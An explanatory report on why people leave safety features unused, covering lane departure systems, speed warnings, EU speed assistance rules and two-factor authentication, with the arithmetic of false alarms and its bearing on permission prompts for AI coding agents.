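# Why People Leave Safety Features Unused, and What That Means for AI Safeguards

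## How a working safety feature can fail to protect

Audible speed warnings, which sound when a car goes over the speed limit, reduce speeding in trials. But when Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) checked 763 cars equipped with one for *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, it was switched on in 14% of them.

A working safety feature gives no protection if its user never turned it on, has turned it off, or ignores it. This is called non-use. It occurs with cars, online accounts, parental controls on children's apps, and AI coding agents, which write and run code and ask the user's permission before certain steps. Many AI safeguards also depend on a person switching something on or reading what appears on a screen, so how much non-use to expect, and what causes it, matters to their design.

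### Terms

Different kinds of non-use leave different traces. A driver who never opens the settings menu leaves the feature at its factory setting, while one who turns it off after a week of beeping has tried it and rejected it. If a driver leaves the feature on but no longer reacts to it, any inspector would still count it as working. Software users do the same thing when they click past a warning without reading it.

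Makers can offer a safety feature in three ways. An opt-in feature is off until the user turns it on. A default-on feature is on from the start, but the user can turn it off. A mandatory feature is on with no approved way to turn it off, though people sometimes find an unapproved one. An interlock, which stops a machine from working until a safety condition is met, is a mechanical form of mandatory feature. Some designs fall between these types, such as a car system that the driver can turn off but that comes back on at the next start.

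Much of the older vocabulary comes from research on pilots and plant operators. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, as when an operator stops watching a machine that then fails. Disuse means neglecting or underusing it, which Parasuraman and Riley said was commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse means designers and managers automating a function without regard for the people who must work with the result, which can lead to both misuse and disuse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) draws on these terms to design tests of how well people work with AI, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether a language model over-relies on a security tool in the way people do.

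The term "disuse" implies that the operator should have used the machine more. "Non-use" is a neutral term that also covers people who leave a feature off because its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The same act can be both disuse and misuse. For example, a permission prompt is a request to approve an AI agent's action before it runs. A programmer who approves every prompt without reading it makes too little use of the prompts and relies too much on the agent.

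### How much protection arrives

A simple product gives the protection that a feature delivers across everyone who has it:

protection delivered = effect when used × activation rate × share of alerts acted on

A safety feature's effect when used is the share of harm it would prevent if everyone had it on and heeded it. Its activation rate is the share of cars, accounts or sessions in which it is on.

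A weaker warning system can prevent more crashes than a stronger one if more drivers keep it on. In a hypothetical example, Warning A would prevent 40% of the relevant crashes if every driver kept it on and obeyed it. Drivers find it irritating, so only 15% keep it on, and they act on 80% of its alerts. It therefore prevents 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 4.8% of the crashes. Warning B would prevent only 10% with full use and obedience, but 90% of drivers keep it on. They also act on 80% of its alerts, so it prevents 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 7.2% of the crashes, 50% more than Warning A.

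If a regulator made Warning A mandatory and drivers kept heeding 80% of the alerts, it would prevent 32% of the crashes. But most of the drivers who had it off disliked it. If drivers heeded only 10% of the alerts, it would prevent 4% of the crashes, less than when drivers could choose whether to use it. A measure that raises one of the three factors can lower another.

For a feature that acts by itself, such as automatic braking, the last factor in the product is the share of interventions that the user lets stand. If the people most at risk are also the least likely to switch a feature on, as one might fear with fast drivers and speed warnings, the true figure is lower than the product of the averages. A published crash reduction may also already reflect non-use, if the researchers compared cars that have a feature with cars that lack it, regardless of whether it was switched on. Multiplying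 that figure by the activation rate would then count non-use twice. In *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American research body behind the inspections by Cox and colleagues, raised the possibility that low use is holding down the measured benefit of lane departure systems, which were on in only a third of the Hondas in an early sample.

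### Why most alarms for a rare danger are false

A false alarm is a warning or a block when there is no danger. A nuisance alert is an alert the user finds needless even if it is technically correct, such as a lane departure beep when a driver changes lanes on purpose without signalling. Better sensors can reduce false alarms, but when a danger is rare, even an accurate sensor can produce more false alarms than correct warnings.

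In a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1998), Raja Parasuraman and P. A. Hancock worked out how often a collision warning would be real. Their hypothetical detector catches 99.23% of impending collisions and sounds in only 0.5% of harmless situations. If 1 in 1,000 traffic situations would end in a collision unless the driver acted, then 100,000 situations include 100 dangerous ones, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also sounds in about 500 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so the driver hears roughly 600 alarms, of which one in six is real. If the danger is ten times rarer, the driver hears about 10 real alarms and the same 500 false ones, so about one in 50 is real.

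In symbols, with *p* for the base rate (how common the danger is), *h* for the share of dangers that the detector catches and *f* for the share of harmless situations in which it sounds, the chance that an alarm is real is

*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When the hazard is rare (*p* is very small), nearly all alarms are false. Raising the detection rate *h* from 99% to 100% then barely changes the chance that an alarm is real, whereas halving the false-alarm rate *f* nearly doubles it.

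A designer can set the detector to sound only on stronger evidence, but it will then miss more dangers. By Parasuraman and Hancock's equations, setting this detector so that four in five alarms are real at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 raises the share of collisions it misses from less than 1% to about 7%. Setting it to sound on weaker evidence is worse for the driver, because more of the alarms are false. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector set to catch 99.9% of collisions gives only one real alarm in 286.

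The same arithmetic applies in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation producing a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected a security officer to ignore such a system entirely, but his evidence on how people tolerate false alarms came from power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet run the experiments on intrusion alarms.

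Whether it is a mistake to ignore alarms that are mostly false depends on how much time and effort a response takes. A glance at the road takes a driver almost no effort, so one real alarm in 50 may well justify it. The same rate is much less likely to justify spending half an hour on each alarm. Permission prompts are an extreme case. A prompt that appears before every action of a certain type also appears before all the harmless ones, so *f* is 100% for that type, and the chance that a given prompt marks a real danger is the base rate.

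### Six rival explanations

False alarms are only one possible explanation for why people leave safety features unused. The table lists six, with the observations that would support or count against each. Friction here means the time, effort and interruption that a feature imposes on its user, or that changing a setting requires.

| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
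| Inertia at the default: people keep the setting they receive | Use follows the factory setting in otherwise similar products | Users end up at the same setting whichever way it starts |
| Friction | Use rises when set-up or response gets quicker and nothing else changes | Removing steps leaves use where it was |
| False alarms | Use falls as needless alerts become more frequent | Use is just as low among people who have had hardly any alerts |
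| Preference for control: people want to make the decision themselves | People refuse an accurate and effortless feature, and accept it once they have the final say | Refusals disappear when the errors and the effort do |
| Not knowing that the feature exists | Telling people about it raises use | People who can describe it use it no more than others |
| A reasoned judgement that it is not worth its cost | Use rises with the user's own risk and falls with the user's own costs | Use is the same at high and low risk |

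Several of these would look the same in ordinary data. Cox and colleagues noted that, according to its manual, the 2017 Mazda CX-5 comes with the speed limit display on and the speed warning off. Of the 164 Mazdas they checked for speed warnings, 77% had those settings and 2% had the audible warning on. Inertia could explain this pattern, but it could also be that most owners had never heard of the warning, or that they knew about it and did not want it.

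Ignorance does not always lower use. IIHS's *Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers* (2022) reported that used-car buyers were much less likely than new-car buyers to know which driver assistance features their cars had, and warned that use might fall as a result. Cox and colleagues found speed warnings on in 79% of the used cars and 68% of those still with a first owner, but the difference was no longer significant after they controlled for make, age, mileage and driver. People who do not know about a feature cannot turn it on or off, so ignorance should lower the use of opt-in features and, if anything, help keep default-on features on.

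Preference for control is the hardest of the six to isolate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several possible causes of under-reliance, including people overrating their own abilities, remembering a machine's past errors, and being uncomfortable with automation to begin with. Only the discomfort is close to a wish for control itself. A driver who thinks "I judge speed better than this thing does" holds a belief about accuracy, which evidence could change. The reasoned judgement has a similar complication, since people can weigh benefits and drawbacks sensibly but start from wrong estimates. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats misjudging automation's usefulness and failing to notice that there is a choice as separate causes of disuse.

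For *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018), Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson built a mock bank account and recruited 150 online workers, who could keep up to $5 if nobody "hacked" them. A script hacked accounts at random, and the researchers told each participant the odds, which were 1%, 20% or 50%. They then offered two-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password, and said it would stop either 50% or 90% of attacks. Because they knew the stakes, the odds and the time spent, they could calculate whether each person chose well. At a 1% risk and 50% protection, two-factor authentication was worth 2.5 cents, or about 18 seconds of work at the participants' estimated wage of $4.97 an hour. At a 50% risk and 90% protection, it was worth $2.25.

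Participants turned the protection on more often when the stated risk was higher, as the reasoned-judgement explanation predicts. But only 48% made the choice that paid best in the first round, and 58% did in a second round some days later. In the lowest-risk group, two-thirds turned on protection that was not worth their time, while 37% of the highest-risk group went without protection that clearly was worth it. Friction also affected the choice, since people who had been slow to log in the first time were somewhat less likely to choose the extra step again.

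Participants' first choice was the best predictor of their second, alone accounting for about 35% of the variation. Redmiles and colleagues read this as anchoring, a tendency to stick with one's first decision. The result is weaker evidence that people stick with defaults, because every participant opened a new account and had to choose again, with no existing setting to leave in place. A stable liking or dislike for security would produce the same pattern. The sample was also small, young and well educated, and participants were told the risk as a percentage, which hardly ever happens outside a laboratory.

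### How researchers measure non-use

Inspection is the most direct method. Cox and colleagues sent trained observers to ten dealerships around Washington, DC, to check the settings of cars that came in for service. The resulting figures don't depend on drivers' memory or self-image, but they describe one moment in one prosperous urban area, at dealerships whose manufacturers had agreed to take part. The observers could study only systems that keep their last setting when the engine stops, because a system that resets at every start will look switched on even if its owner turns it off on each trip. Inspection also reveals only the setting, so it can measure the activation rate but not the share of alerts that drivers act on.

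Logs can supply that last factor, often on a very large scale. *Asking for a Friend* (2018) compared survey answers about software updates with 517,932 recorded responses to 11 update messages. Carmakers' data links and crash recorders provide similar records for cars, although crash recorders cover only cars that crashed. Other researchers install monitoring software on participants' own computers, as *What breach?* (2020) did to study how people learn of security incidents, but people who agree to this may be unusual. Logs also record clicks without the reasons for them, so a user who read a warning and sensibly dismissed it leaves the same record as one who never read it.

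Researchers have to ask people for their reasons, but the answers are an unreliable measure of what people do. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) compared 122 people's survey answers with six weeks of data on their behaviour, and found that self-reports were accurate for only a fairly small number of behaviours. Expertise does not obviously make self-reports more accurate. In *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022), 55 participants who worked in IT said their trust in a website's security certificate was affected by how long ago it had expired, but only 36 of them had opened the certificate to check.

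Questions about the future have another weakness, because respondents have not yet lived with the feature. In a survey that Cox and colleagues cite, more than 60% of American drivers were open to keeping an audible speed warning on if their car had one. The large gap between that figure and the 14% from the dealerships may not mean that drivers act differently from what they say, because the two figures come from different people and at least some of the inspected cars had probably left the factory with the sound off.

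## Lane departure systems that drivers switched off

IIHS sent observers to dealerships in 2015, 2016 and 2023 to see how many drivers keep their lane departure systems on. In the first study, which covered only Hondas, about a third of drivers did. The share was 51% in the second study and 87% in the third. Better design probably explains much of the rise, although the inspections cannot prove it. Surveys of drivers about their own habits give less favourable results.

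### How the systems work and why they alert so often

A lane departure warning system uses a camera to track the painted lines and alerts the driver when the car crosses one without a turn signal. The alert is usually a beep or a vibration in the seat or steering wheel. Lane departure prevention also steers slightly or brakes lightly on one side to bring the car back. Many cars have both functions and let the driver turn off one and keep the other. The difference matters most when the driver is distracted or drowsy, because a warning helps only if the driver notices it and reacts, while prevention makes the first correction by itself.

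The camera cannot distinguish a drift from a planned lane change, so the system relies on the turn signal to tell them apart. Many drivers do not signal consistently, as ITS International noted in its coverage of the Honda inspections. Every unsignalled lane change then sets off a nuisance alert, while poor road markings cause false alarms. *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers* summarises interviews with 301 owners of cars that could only warn. Of these owners, 47% had received erroneous warnings, usually where the markings were poor or covered, and 41% found the system annoying, although 75% said it made them safer drivers.

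*Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2016) followed 1,958 Chevrolets and Cadillacs for about a year through OnStar, General Motors' built-in data link. With the system on, the median rate was 37 lane alerts per 100 miles. The alert for an imminent collision came about once per 100 miles, even at the setting that gave the earliest warning. Drivers of the Chevrolets, whose systems could only beep, had the lane warning off 71% of the time and the collision alert off 17%.

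Most of the collision alerts were needless too. Only about one in five came when the car was approaching a slowing or stopped vehicle, and the others typically called for little response. So a low share of useful alerts cannot by itself explain why drivers turned off the lane system and kept the collision system. The number of alerts per trip explains this better. At the median rates, a driver with a 30-mile commute would get about 11 lane alerts per trip, but a collision alert on only one trip in three. Drivers may also value collision warnings more.

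Many of these drivers seem to have tried the lane warning before rejecting it. The time it was switched off rose over roughly the first 10,000 miles, about a year of driving, and then held steady. Drivers with high monthly mileage had over 40% greater odds of turning it off. Neither pattern would have appeared if owners had kept the factory setting.

### What the inspectors found

In the Honda study, all but one of 184 cars with both systems had forward collision warning on, but only a third had lane departure warning on. The lane departure share was the same once the sample had grown to 265. Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, later found a similar contrast in data from crash recorders. Their paper, *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, covers 150 Hondas of model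 year 2016 or newer that crashed between 2017 and 2021. The front crash system was on in 149 of the cars and the lane system in 73, or 49%.

In the second round of inspections, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018) checked cars from nine manufacturers, reporting the results in *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*. Lane systems were on in 51% of 983 cars. Front crash prevention (a collision warning, automatic braking or both) was on in 93% of the cars that also had it, and blind-spot monitoring was on in 99%. When the researchers surveyed some of the owners, those with the lane system off were more likely than those with it on to call the warnings distracting and unnecessary, though they may partly have been justifying a choice they had already made.

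Blind-spot monitoring shows that drivers don't always switch off systems that alert them often. It lights a visual signal whenever another vehicle is in the driver's blind spot, which must happen constantly on a busy motorway, but a driver who is staying in lane can safely ignore it. Collision alerts are more intrusive but rare, whereas lane alerts were frequent and, in many cars, loud. The difference between how drivers treated lane systems and front crash prevention may not be due to annoyance alone, because the controls also differed. IIHS pointed out that drivers could turn off most of the lane systems with one push of a button, which was not true of front crash prevention.

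In the third round, Cox and colleagues checked 2,384 cars from six manufacturers and found that the lane system was at least partly turned on in 87% of them. The rate differed greatly between makes.

| Make | Cars | Lane system on | Warning by sound or vibration | How the driver turns it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kia | 41 | 56% | Sound | Button |
| Hyundai | 202 | 63% | Sound | Button |
| Honda | 374 | 75% | Vibration, then sound | Button or menu, by model |
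| Ford | 325 | 78% | Vibration | Button |
| Volvo | 724 | 93% | Vibration | Menu in most models |
| Mazda | 718 | 99% | Driver's choice | Button or menu, by model |

The observers spent longer at the Mazda and Volvo dealerships than at the others, so these two makes, which had the highest rates, supplied 60% of the sample. Without them the figure falls to 73% (683 of 942 cars), still well above 51%. Among the four manufacturers in both studies, the share of cars with the steering function on rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo. It could not rise at Mazda, because the 2016 sample had only two Mazdas with that function and both had it on.

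Automatic emergency braking was on in 93% of the cars where observers could check it, but by 2023 there were only 293 such cars. Most newer cars from the six manufacturers either give the driver no way to disable it or turn it back on at every start. Ford F-150 pickup trucks had the highest share with the system off, at 14%. Ford lets F-150 owners turn it off because they may mount equipment such as a snow plough on the front bumper, so some of them probably had good reason to do so.

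### Why more drivers kept the systems on

The biggest of three changes manufacturers made between 2016 and 2023 was from warning drivers to steering the car. In the 2016 sample, 44% of cars could correct their own course, compared with 99% in the 2023 sample. Cars with this feature, called lane departure prevention, were already 35% more likely to have the system on in 2016 than cars that only gave warnings. An IIHS follow-up, which Cox and colleagues cite, found that the prevention systems drivers left on more often also intervened earlier and stopped more drifts. This suggests that drivers leave a system on when it works well.

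The 2023 data add little on this point. Cox and colleagues estimated that prevention systems were 54% more likely to be on than warning-only systems, but they saw only 22 cars with warning-only systems. All 12 Mazdas had the warning on, while only one of the 10 Hyundais did. Among the Fords, 35% had the steering on and 42% had only the warning on. The inspection could not show whether drivers in the second group had rejected the steering or had never changed a setting.

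Many carmakers replaced warning sounds with vibration. In 2016, vibrating systems were on in 54% of the cars that had them, and beeping systems in 46%. The gap was much larger in the General Motors data. Cadillac drivers could choose between beeps and a vibrating seat, and chose the seat 90% of the time. With the seat selected, they had the lane warning off 38% of the time, against 71% for Chevrolet drivers, who had only beeps. Drivers may prefer the vibrating seat partly because it is less embarrassing in front of passengers and easier to ignore. But the drivers were not randomly assigned their cars, and Cadillac and Chevrolet buyers differ in other ways, so the type of warning may not explain the whole gap.

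The third change was to the off switch. In 2016, the Volvo XC90 was the only model observed without a one-push button. Its drivers had to go through several steps in a menu to turn the system off, and it was on in 86% of the cars. By 2023, about half the cars used a menu instead of a button. Lane systems were on in 93% of the cars with a menu and 81% of those with a button. After adjusting for make, age, mileage, type of system and driver, Cox and colleagues estimated that systems with a menu were 15% more likely to be on.

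The Mazdas complicate this result. Of the 452 with a button that turned the system off for good, 99% had it on, and so did practically all of the 254 with a menu. (The menu cars also had a button that turned the system off for one trip, but the observers could not detect its use.) A button evidently reduces use very little when few drivers want to turn the system off. If a menu raises use mainly where drivers dislike the system, some drivers in the 87% would turn it off if that were easier, and they may not pay much attention to its warnings.

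These changes often came together in the same cars. The two makes with the lowest rates, Kia and Hyundai, used both sound and buttons. Ford also used buttons, but with vibration instead of sound, and its rate was higher. This is consistent with drivers disliking beeps, but two or three makes are too few to rule out other differences between them. Cars in the 2023 sample also came from later model years, and their cameras may have made fewer mistakes.

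Drivers' attitudes may also have changed. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, saw the results as a sign of growing awareness that such technology improves safety, while Aimee Cox, who led the study, credited both better designs and growing acceptance. The inspections can't show how much each contributed, because each round covered different cars and drivers, and the designs changed between rounds. Among Hondas alone, the share with the lane system on rose from a third in 2015 to 49% in the crash-recorder data and 75% in 2023, but Honda was changing its systems over the same years.

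An experiment could separate some of the causes. NHTSA's *Examining the Effectiveness of Lane Departure Warning and Lane Keep Assist* plans one with 50 drivers, partly to learn why drivers turn the alerts off. On a test track, the drivers would try different kinds of alert in a purpose-built car and rate them. Thirty would then drive the same car on public roads for two two-hour sessions, with three kinds of alert and two timings. The other 20 would drive a production car with warning, steering assistance, both or neither. This would isolate each feature's effect on how people drive and what they say they like. The sessions would be too short to show which systems drivers keep on, since the General Motors drivers took about a year to settle on a setting.

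### What non-use cost in crashes

*Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (Cicchino, 2018) compared cars that had lane departure warning with cars of the same models that did not, using police reports from 25 American states for 2009 to 2015. The study covered single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes, the types the warning is meant to prevent. After adjustment for differences between the drivers, cars with the system had 11% fewer of these crashes and 21% fewer of those that caused injuries. The injury result just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p<0.06).

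Both figures cover every equipped car, on or off, so they already reflect non-use. To estimate what the warning would do if every driver kept it on, one can divide the measured reduction by the activation rate:

reduction at full activation = measured reduction ÷ activation rate

Nobody knows how many of the cars in Cicchino's study had the warning switched on, but the first two rounds of inspections give a plausible range. If it was on in 51% of the cars, full activation would have cut relevant crashes by about 22% and injury crashes by about 41%. If it was on in only a third, as in the early Hondas, the reductions would have been about 33% and 63%. Across that range, non-use would have eliminated between half and two-thirds of the possible benefit.

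IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017) estimated that lane departure warning would have prevented nearly 85,000 police-reported crashes in 2015 if every passenger vehicle had had it. That figure assumes that drivers would have turned it off as often as they did in the study. By the same calculation, keeping it on all the time would have prevented roughly 80,000 to 170,000 more. Cicchino thought that constant use would produce results similar to those of earlier studies, which had found about half as many relevant crashes among trucks with the warning in American fleets and 53% fewer relevant injury crashes among Volvos with it in Sweden.

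The division assumes that drivers who turned the warning off would have benefited from it as much as those who kept it on, which is doubtful. Drivers who found the beeping intolerable might have learned to ignore it if they had left it on. But Chevrolet drivers in the General Motors study who spent more time over the right-hand line turned the warning off more, so the drivers who drifted most may have been the ones without it. The calculation also assumes that the warning did nothing for drivers who had it off, although some may have picked up better signalling habits before they turned it off.

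The lower end of the range seems more plausible. IIHS researchers looked at 631 lane-drift crashes and found that 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated, for example by sleep or illness. If none of them could have responded, a warning could have prevented at most about two-thirds of such crashes, and a 63% reduction would have required nearly all the other drivers to react in time. People who paid extra for the warning may also have already been more careful drivers. Adjusting for driver characteristics reduced the estimate for all relevant crashes from 18% to 11%. If that adjustment was incomplete, dividing by the activation rate magnifies the remaining error.

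If non-use was holding the benefit down, the rise to 87% should show up in later crash statistics, and Harkey expects it to. Among the later estimates listed by Wiacek and colleagues, one found 8% fewer lane-departure crashes with warning alone and 17% fewer with warning and steering, while another found 9% fewer with the combination. These studies also had data only on which cars had the systems, not on whether they were switched on. The same was true of a large study by a partnership of NHTSA and carmakers, described in *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* by MITRE, the research organisation that works with the partnership. The study's researchers planned to find out in future work whether each system was on at the time of the crash. In a later analysis, MITRE reported significantly fewer relevant injury crashes in cars with lane keeping assistance.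 Without activation data, such results cannot show how much of an improvement came from better steering assistance and how much from drivers leaving it on.

### Why surveys find more switching off

In several recent surveys, drivers report switching systems off much more than the 2023 inspections suggest. The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025, and 54% said they turned off at least one of five assistance features at least some of the time. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* covers a survey of 1,350 British motorists that the dealership group Dick Lovett commissioned in summer 2026. Smy's *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows* gives figures from the insurer AAMI. The European Transport Safety Council's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey*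 (2026) presents the German Road Safety Council's survey of more than 500 truck drivers.

| Survey | Lane system | Automatic emergency braking | What drivers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| British car owners (Which?) | 42% | 34% | Turning it off, at least some of the time |
| British motorists (Carscoops) | Nearly 18% | 21% | Avoiding the lane system; disabling the braking |
| Australian drivers (Smy) | 45% | 16% | Turning it off, among those who had turned something off |
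| German truck drivers (ETSC) | 56% | 5% | Turning it off |

The Australian figure of 16% for emergency braking is almost certainly a share of the drivers who had turned something off, though Smy compares it with the 34% from Which? as if both were shares of all drivers. Adaptive cruise control, the second most common choice, accounted for 17% of that smaller group. Fewer than one in five Australian drivers had turned anything off, so the 16% would be about 3% of all drivers. By the same calculation, about 9% of all drivers named the lane system as the one they turned off first, and neither figure conflicts with the inspections.

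The British figures from Which? are higher than those from dealerships, which may be because they measure something different. An observer at a dealership records whether the system is off at that moment, while Which? counted anyone who turns it off some of the time. If 42% of drivers turned off their lane system and each had it off on three trips in ten, an inspection on a random day would find it off in about 13% of cars, the same share as in the 2023 study. For emergency braking, 34% of drivers turning it off on one trip in five would give about 7%, which also matches. Nobody has measured how often these drivers turn the systems off, so these calculations show only that both results could be true.

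The cars and roads differ too. Since July 2024, all newly registered cars in the European Union have had to have emergency lane keeping, and Which? says that most British cars run software designed for both markets. One owner complained that her car corrected its steering as she crossed the centre line to pass parked cars in Greater Manchester. In response, Hyundai told Which? that drivers could turn such systems off each time they started the car. A driver who dislikes such a system therefore has to turn it off on every trip, and the American inspections excluded systems that come back on at every start. Lane systems probably make the mistake she described more often on narrow streets than on the wide roads around Washington.

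Owners' own reports can overstate or understate how much they use a system. Of the 301 early owners with warning-only systems, 69% said they always used them, a higher share than inspectors found in either of the first two rounds. People may also be mistaken about which feature they turned off, or whether they have it. Among 184 owners of an early steering system in the same research, 22% did not know that their car had one. Drivers had to turn the system on for each trip, and only 15% always had it on.

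Sponsors may have influenced the survey questions. Which? had received hundreds of complaints about these systems in the preceding year, and a dealership group gains publicity from a striking result. IIHS also has interests, since insurers fund it, and carmakers helped choose the dealerships in its last study. But question wording has less effect on the result when an observer reads the setting off a screen.

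Despite these differences, most of the surveys support the contrast between lane systems and the rest. The FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026), based on a survey of more than 13,500 motoring club members in seven European countries, found that drivers trusted and often used adaptive cruise control, but that many thought lane keeping less reliable and used it less. The British results for emergency braking are the exception, and in the dealer's survey more people disabled the braking than avoided the lane system. Many of those respondents complained that the assistance systems were too aggressive. Braking for no reason is far more alarming than a beep, so a few incidents may be enough to make a driver turn the feature off.

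ETSC attributes the German truck drivers' low acceptance largely to poor training. About 32% had received no briefing on the technology, and 45% had relied on informal instructions from colleagues. Better training may well help, but poor training does not easily explain why the same drivers were eleven times as likely to turn off lane keeping as emergency braking. More than half (53%) said frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracted or annoyed them.

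## Speed warnings required by European law

Since 7 July 2024, the European Union has required every new car, van, lorry and bus to have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which detects the speed limit and either warns a speeding driver or limits the vehicle's speed. Drivers may turn it off, but it comes back on the next time the vehicle starts. Carmakers must report how much people drive with it off, but the European Commission does not appear to have published the figures. Most of the evidence on whether drivers will put up with ISA therefore comes from American inspections, simulator and accuracy tests, and company fleets whose drivers did not choose it.

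### What the rules allow

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires each car to display the current speed limit, which the car works out from road signs, map data or both. When the driver exceeds that limit, the car must respond in one of four ways, and the manufacturer chooses which.

| Response | What the driver notices | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal pressure | The accelerator pushes back against the foot | 20 seconds |
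| Speed control | The car cuts its own power to return to the limit | Until the driver overrides it |
| Flash, then sound | The limit display flashes, then a sound follows | 5 seconds of sound |
| Flash, then pedal | The limit display flashes, then the pedal vibrates or pushes back | 12 seconds of pedal feedback |

In the version that uses a flash and a sound, the display starts flashing within a second and a half. The sound follows after six seconds if the driver stays just over the limit, or after three at 30% over. It has to stop within five seconds, and it does not start again while the driver's speed and the limit stay the same. Someone who holds 140 km/h where the limit is 120 therefore hears at most five seconds of sound, no matter how long they keep driving at that speed. A driver can defeat this version by waiting, and the system will still count as on.

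Drivers can also turn off the whole system or only its response to speeding. Carmakers may offer a mute option that stops the sound but leaves the display flashing. In cars with speed control, drivers override it by pressing the accelerator harder, and the rules forbid designs that require pressing the pedal all the way down.

### A setting that lasts one trip

ISA comes back on every time the car starts, so drivers who don't want it have to keep turning it off. A driver who turns it off three times a day does so about 1,100 times a year, which takes about an hour and a half at five seconds each time. The reset also means that if a driver turns ISA off after it makes several mistakes in one town, it is on again the next morning, and it is on for anyone else who uses the car.

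An early steering system had to be turned on for each trip, and few owners always did so. ISA instead turns itself back on for each trip, so drivers have to make an effort to turn it off, and those who only mildly dislike it will probably leave it on. Those who cannot stand it may come to turn it off as automatically as they fasten their seat belts, in which case the reset would waste their time without making anyone safer.

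The size of the second group depends partly on how easy it is to turn ISA off. ETSC wanted drivers to need a sequence of actions to turn it off, and to be able to do so only when stationary. The final rules on switching off include neither condition, but they do require that turning ISA back on take no more actions than turning it off.

### The dispute over sound

Safety groups most strongly opposed the flash followed by a delayed sound, often called the audio or sound-only version. In its 2020 response to the draft rules, ETSC argued that drivers would find the sound annoying and turn the system off. It wanted the rules to allow only speed control and an accelerator that pushes back. ETSC said these could cut fatal collisions by 20–25%, compared with 5–10% for a purely visual warning, but nobody had tested a flash followed by a delayed sound.

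ETSC based its case on three pieces of evidence about simpler sounds. In a University of Leeds study commissioned by ETSC, 30 people drove a simulated 14.3 km route without ISA and then with each of five versions of it. They rated all five as useful. On a satisfaction scale from −2 to 2, the sound scored −0.78 and a vibrating pedal −0.80. Speed control had the only positive score, 0.23. The pedal that pushes back, which ETSC favoured, scored slightly below zero.

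The second piece of evidence came from TomTom, the navigation company, which examined the settings of more than 100,000 users of its AmiGO app. The app's audible speed warning was opt-in, and 79% had turned it on, but 30% of those later turned it off again. ETSC treated 30% as a cautious estimate of how many drivers would turn off a similar warning in a car, because the app's sound was less intrusive. The estimate is probably also cautious because these users had chosen the warning, whereas a default-on system also reaches drivers who never wanted one. Still, about 55% of all the app's users kept the warning on, four times the share that IIHS found in American cars, so many drivers do tolerate an audible warning.

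ETSC also cited a survey by ACEA, the European carmakers' association, which found that drivers would be 90% likely to switch off an acoustic system. Yet RAC's *Mandatory speed limiters set for UK cars ‘can be overridden’* reports that the EU allowed acoustic systems "after industry pressure". They probably appealed to manufacturers because they require no change to the accelerator.

The Commission explained its reasons in a memorandum accompanying the Council of the European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 23.6.2021* (2021). It gave manufacturers a choice because not every type of response suits every engine and gearbox. It ruled out a visual warning alone, which it estimated would be 20% less effective because drivers miss it. It considered sound very effective but annoying. A warning that flashes first and sounds only if the driver does not react was meant to get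 most of the benefit with less of the annoyance. The Commission conceded that there was no conclusive evidence on which of the four responses would work best or annoy drivers least, since nearly all the research had come from laboratories. It promised to assess them on real roads by the end of 2025, but no published results seem to exist.

### The warning that people keep and the warning they notice

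The American inspections support ETSC's concern about sound. IIHS reported that visual speed warnings were on in 71% of the cars that had them, compared with 14% for audible ones. It also warned that drivers can easily miss a purely visual alert, so the type they more often leave on may be the less effective one when they speed.

As a rough calculation, if the Commission's estimate is right and a visual warning is 20% less effective than an audible one, a visual warning that is on in 71% of cars delivers 0.80 × 0.71 = 57% of the benefit of an audible warning that every driver kept on. An audible warning that is on in 14% of cars delivers 14%. At these rates of use, the visual warning would have to be about 80% less effective than the audible one before the two delivered the same benefit.

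On ETSC's figures, a visual warning would cut fatal collisions by 7.5% with full use, and by about 5% at an activation rate of 71%. An accelerator that pushes back would cut them by 22.5% if all drivers used it, so it would match the warning's 5% even if only a quarter of drivers kept it on.

The American rates only partly reflect what people tolerate, because some of the cars came with the sound off. The rates also don't show whether drivers look at the visual warning.

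The European design lets drivers make the same compromise. If the carmaker provides a mute function, a driver who dislikes the sound can mute it and keep the flash. The Commission considered the flash insufficient on its own, but it is still better than no warning. Without a mute function, the driver has to keep the sound or turn off the whole warning.

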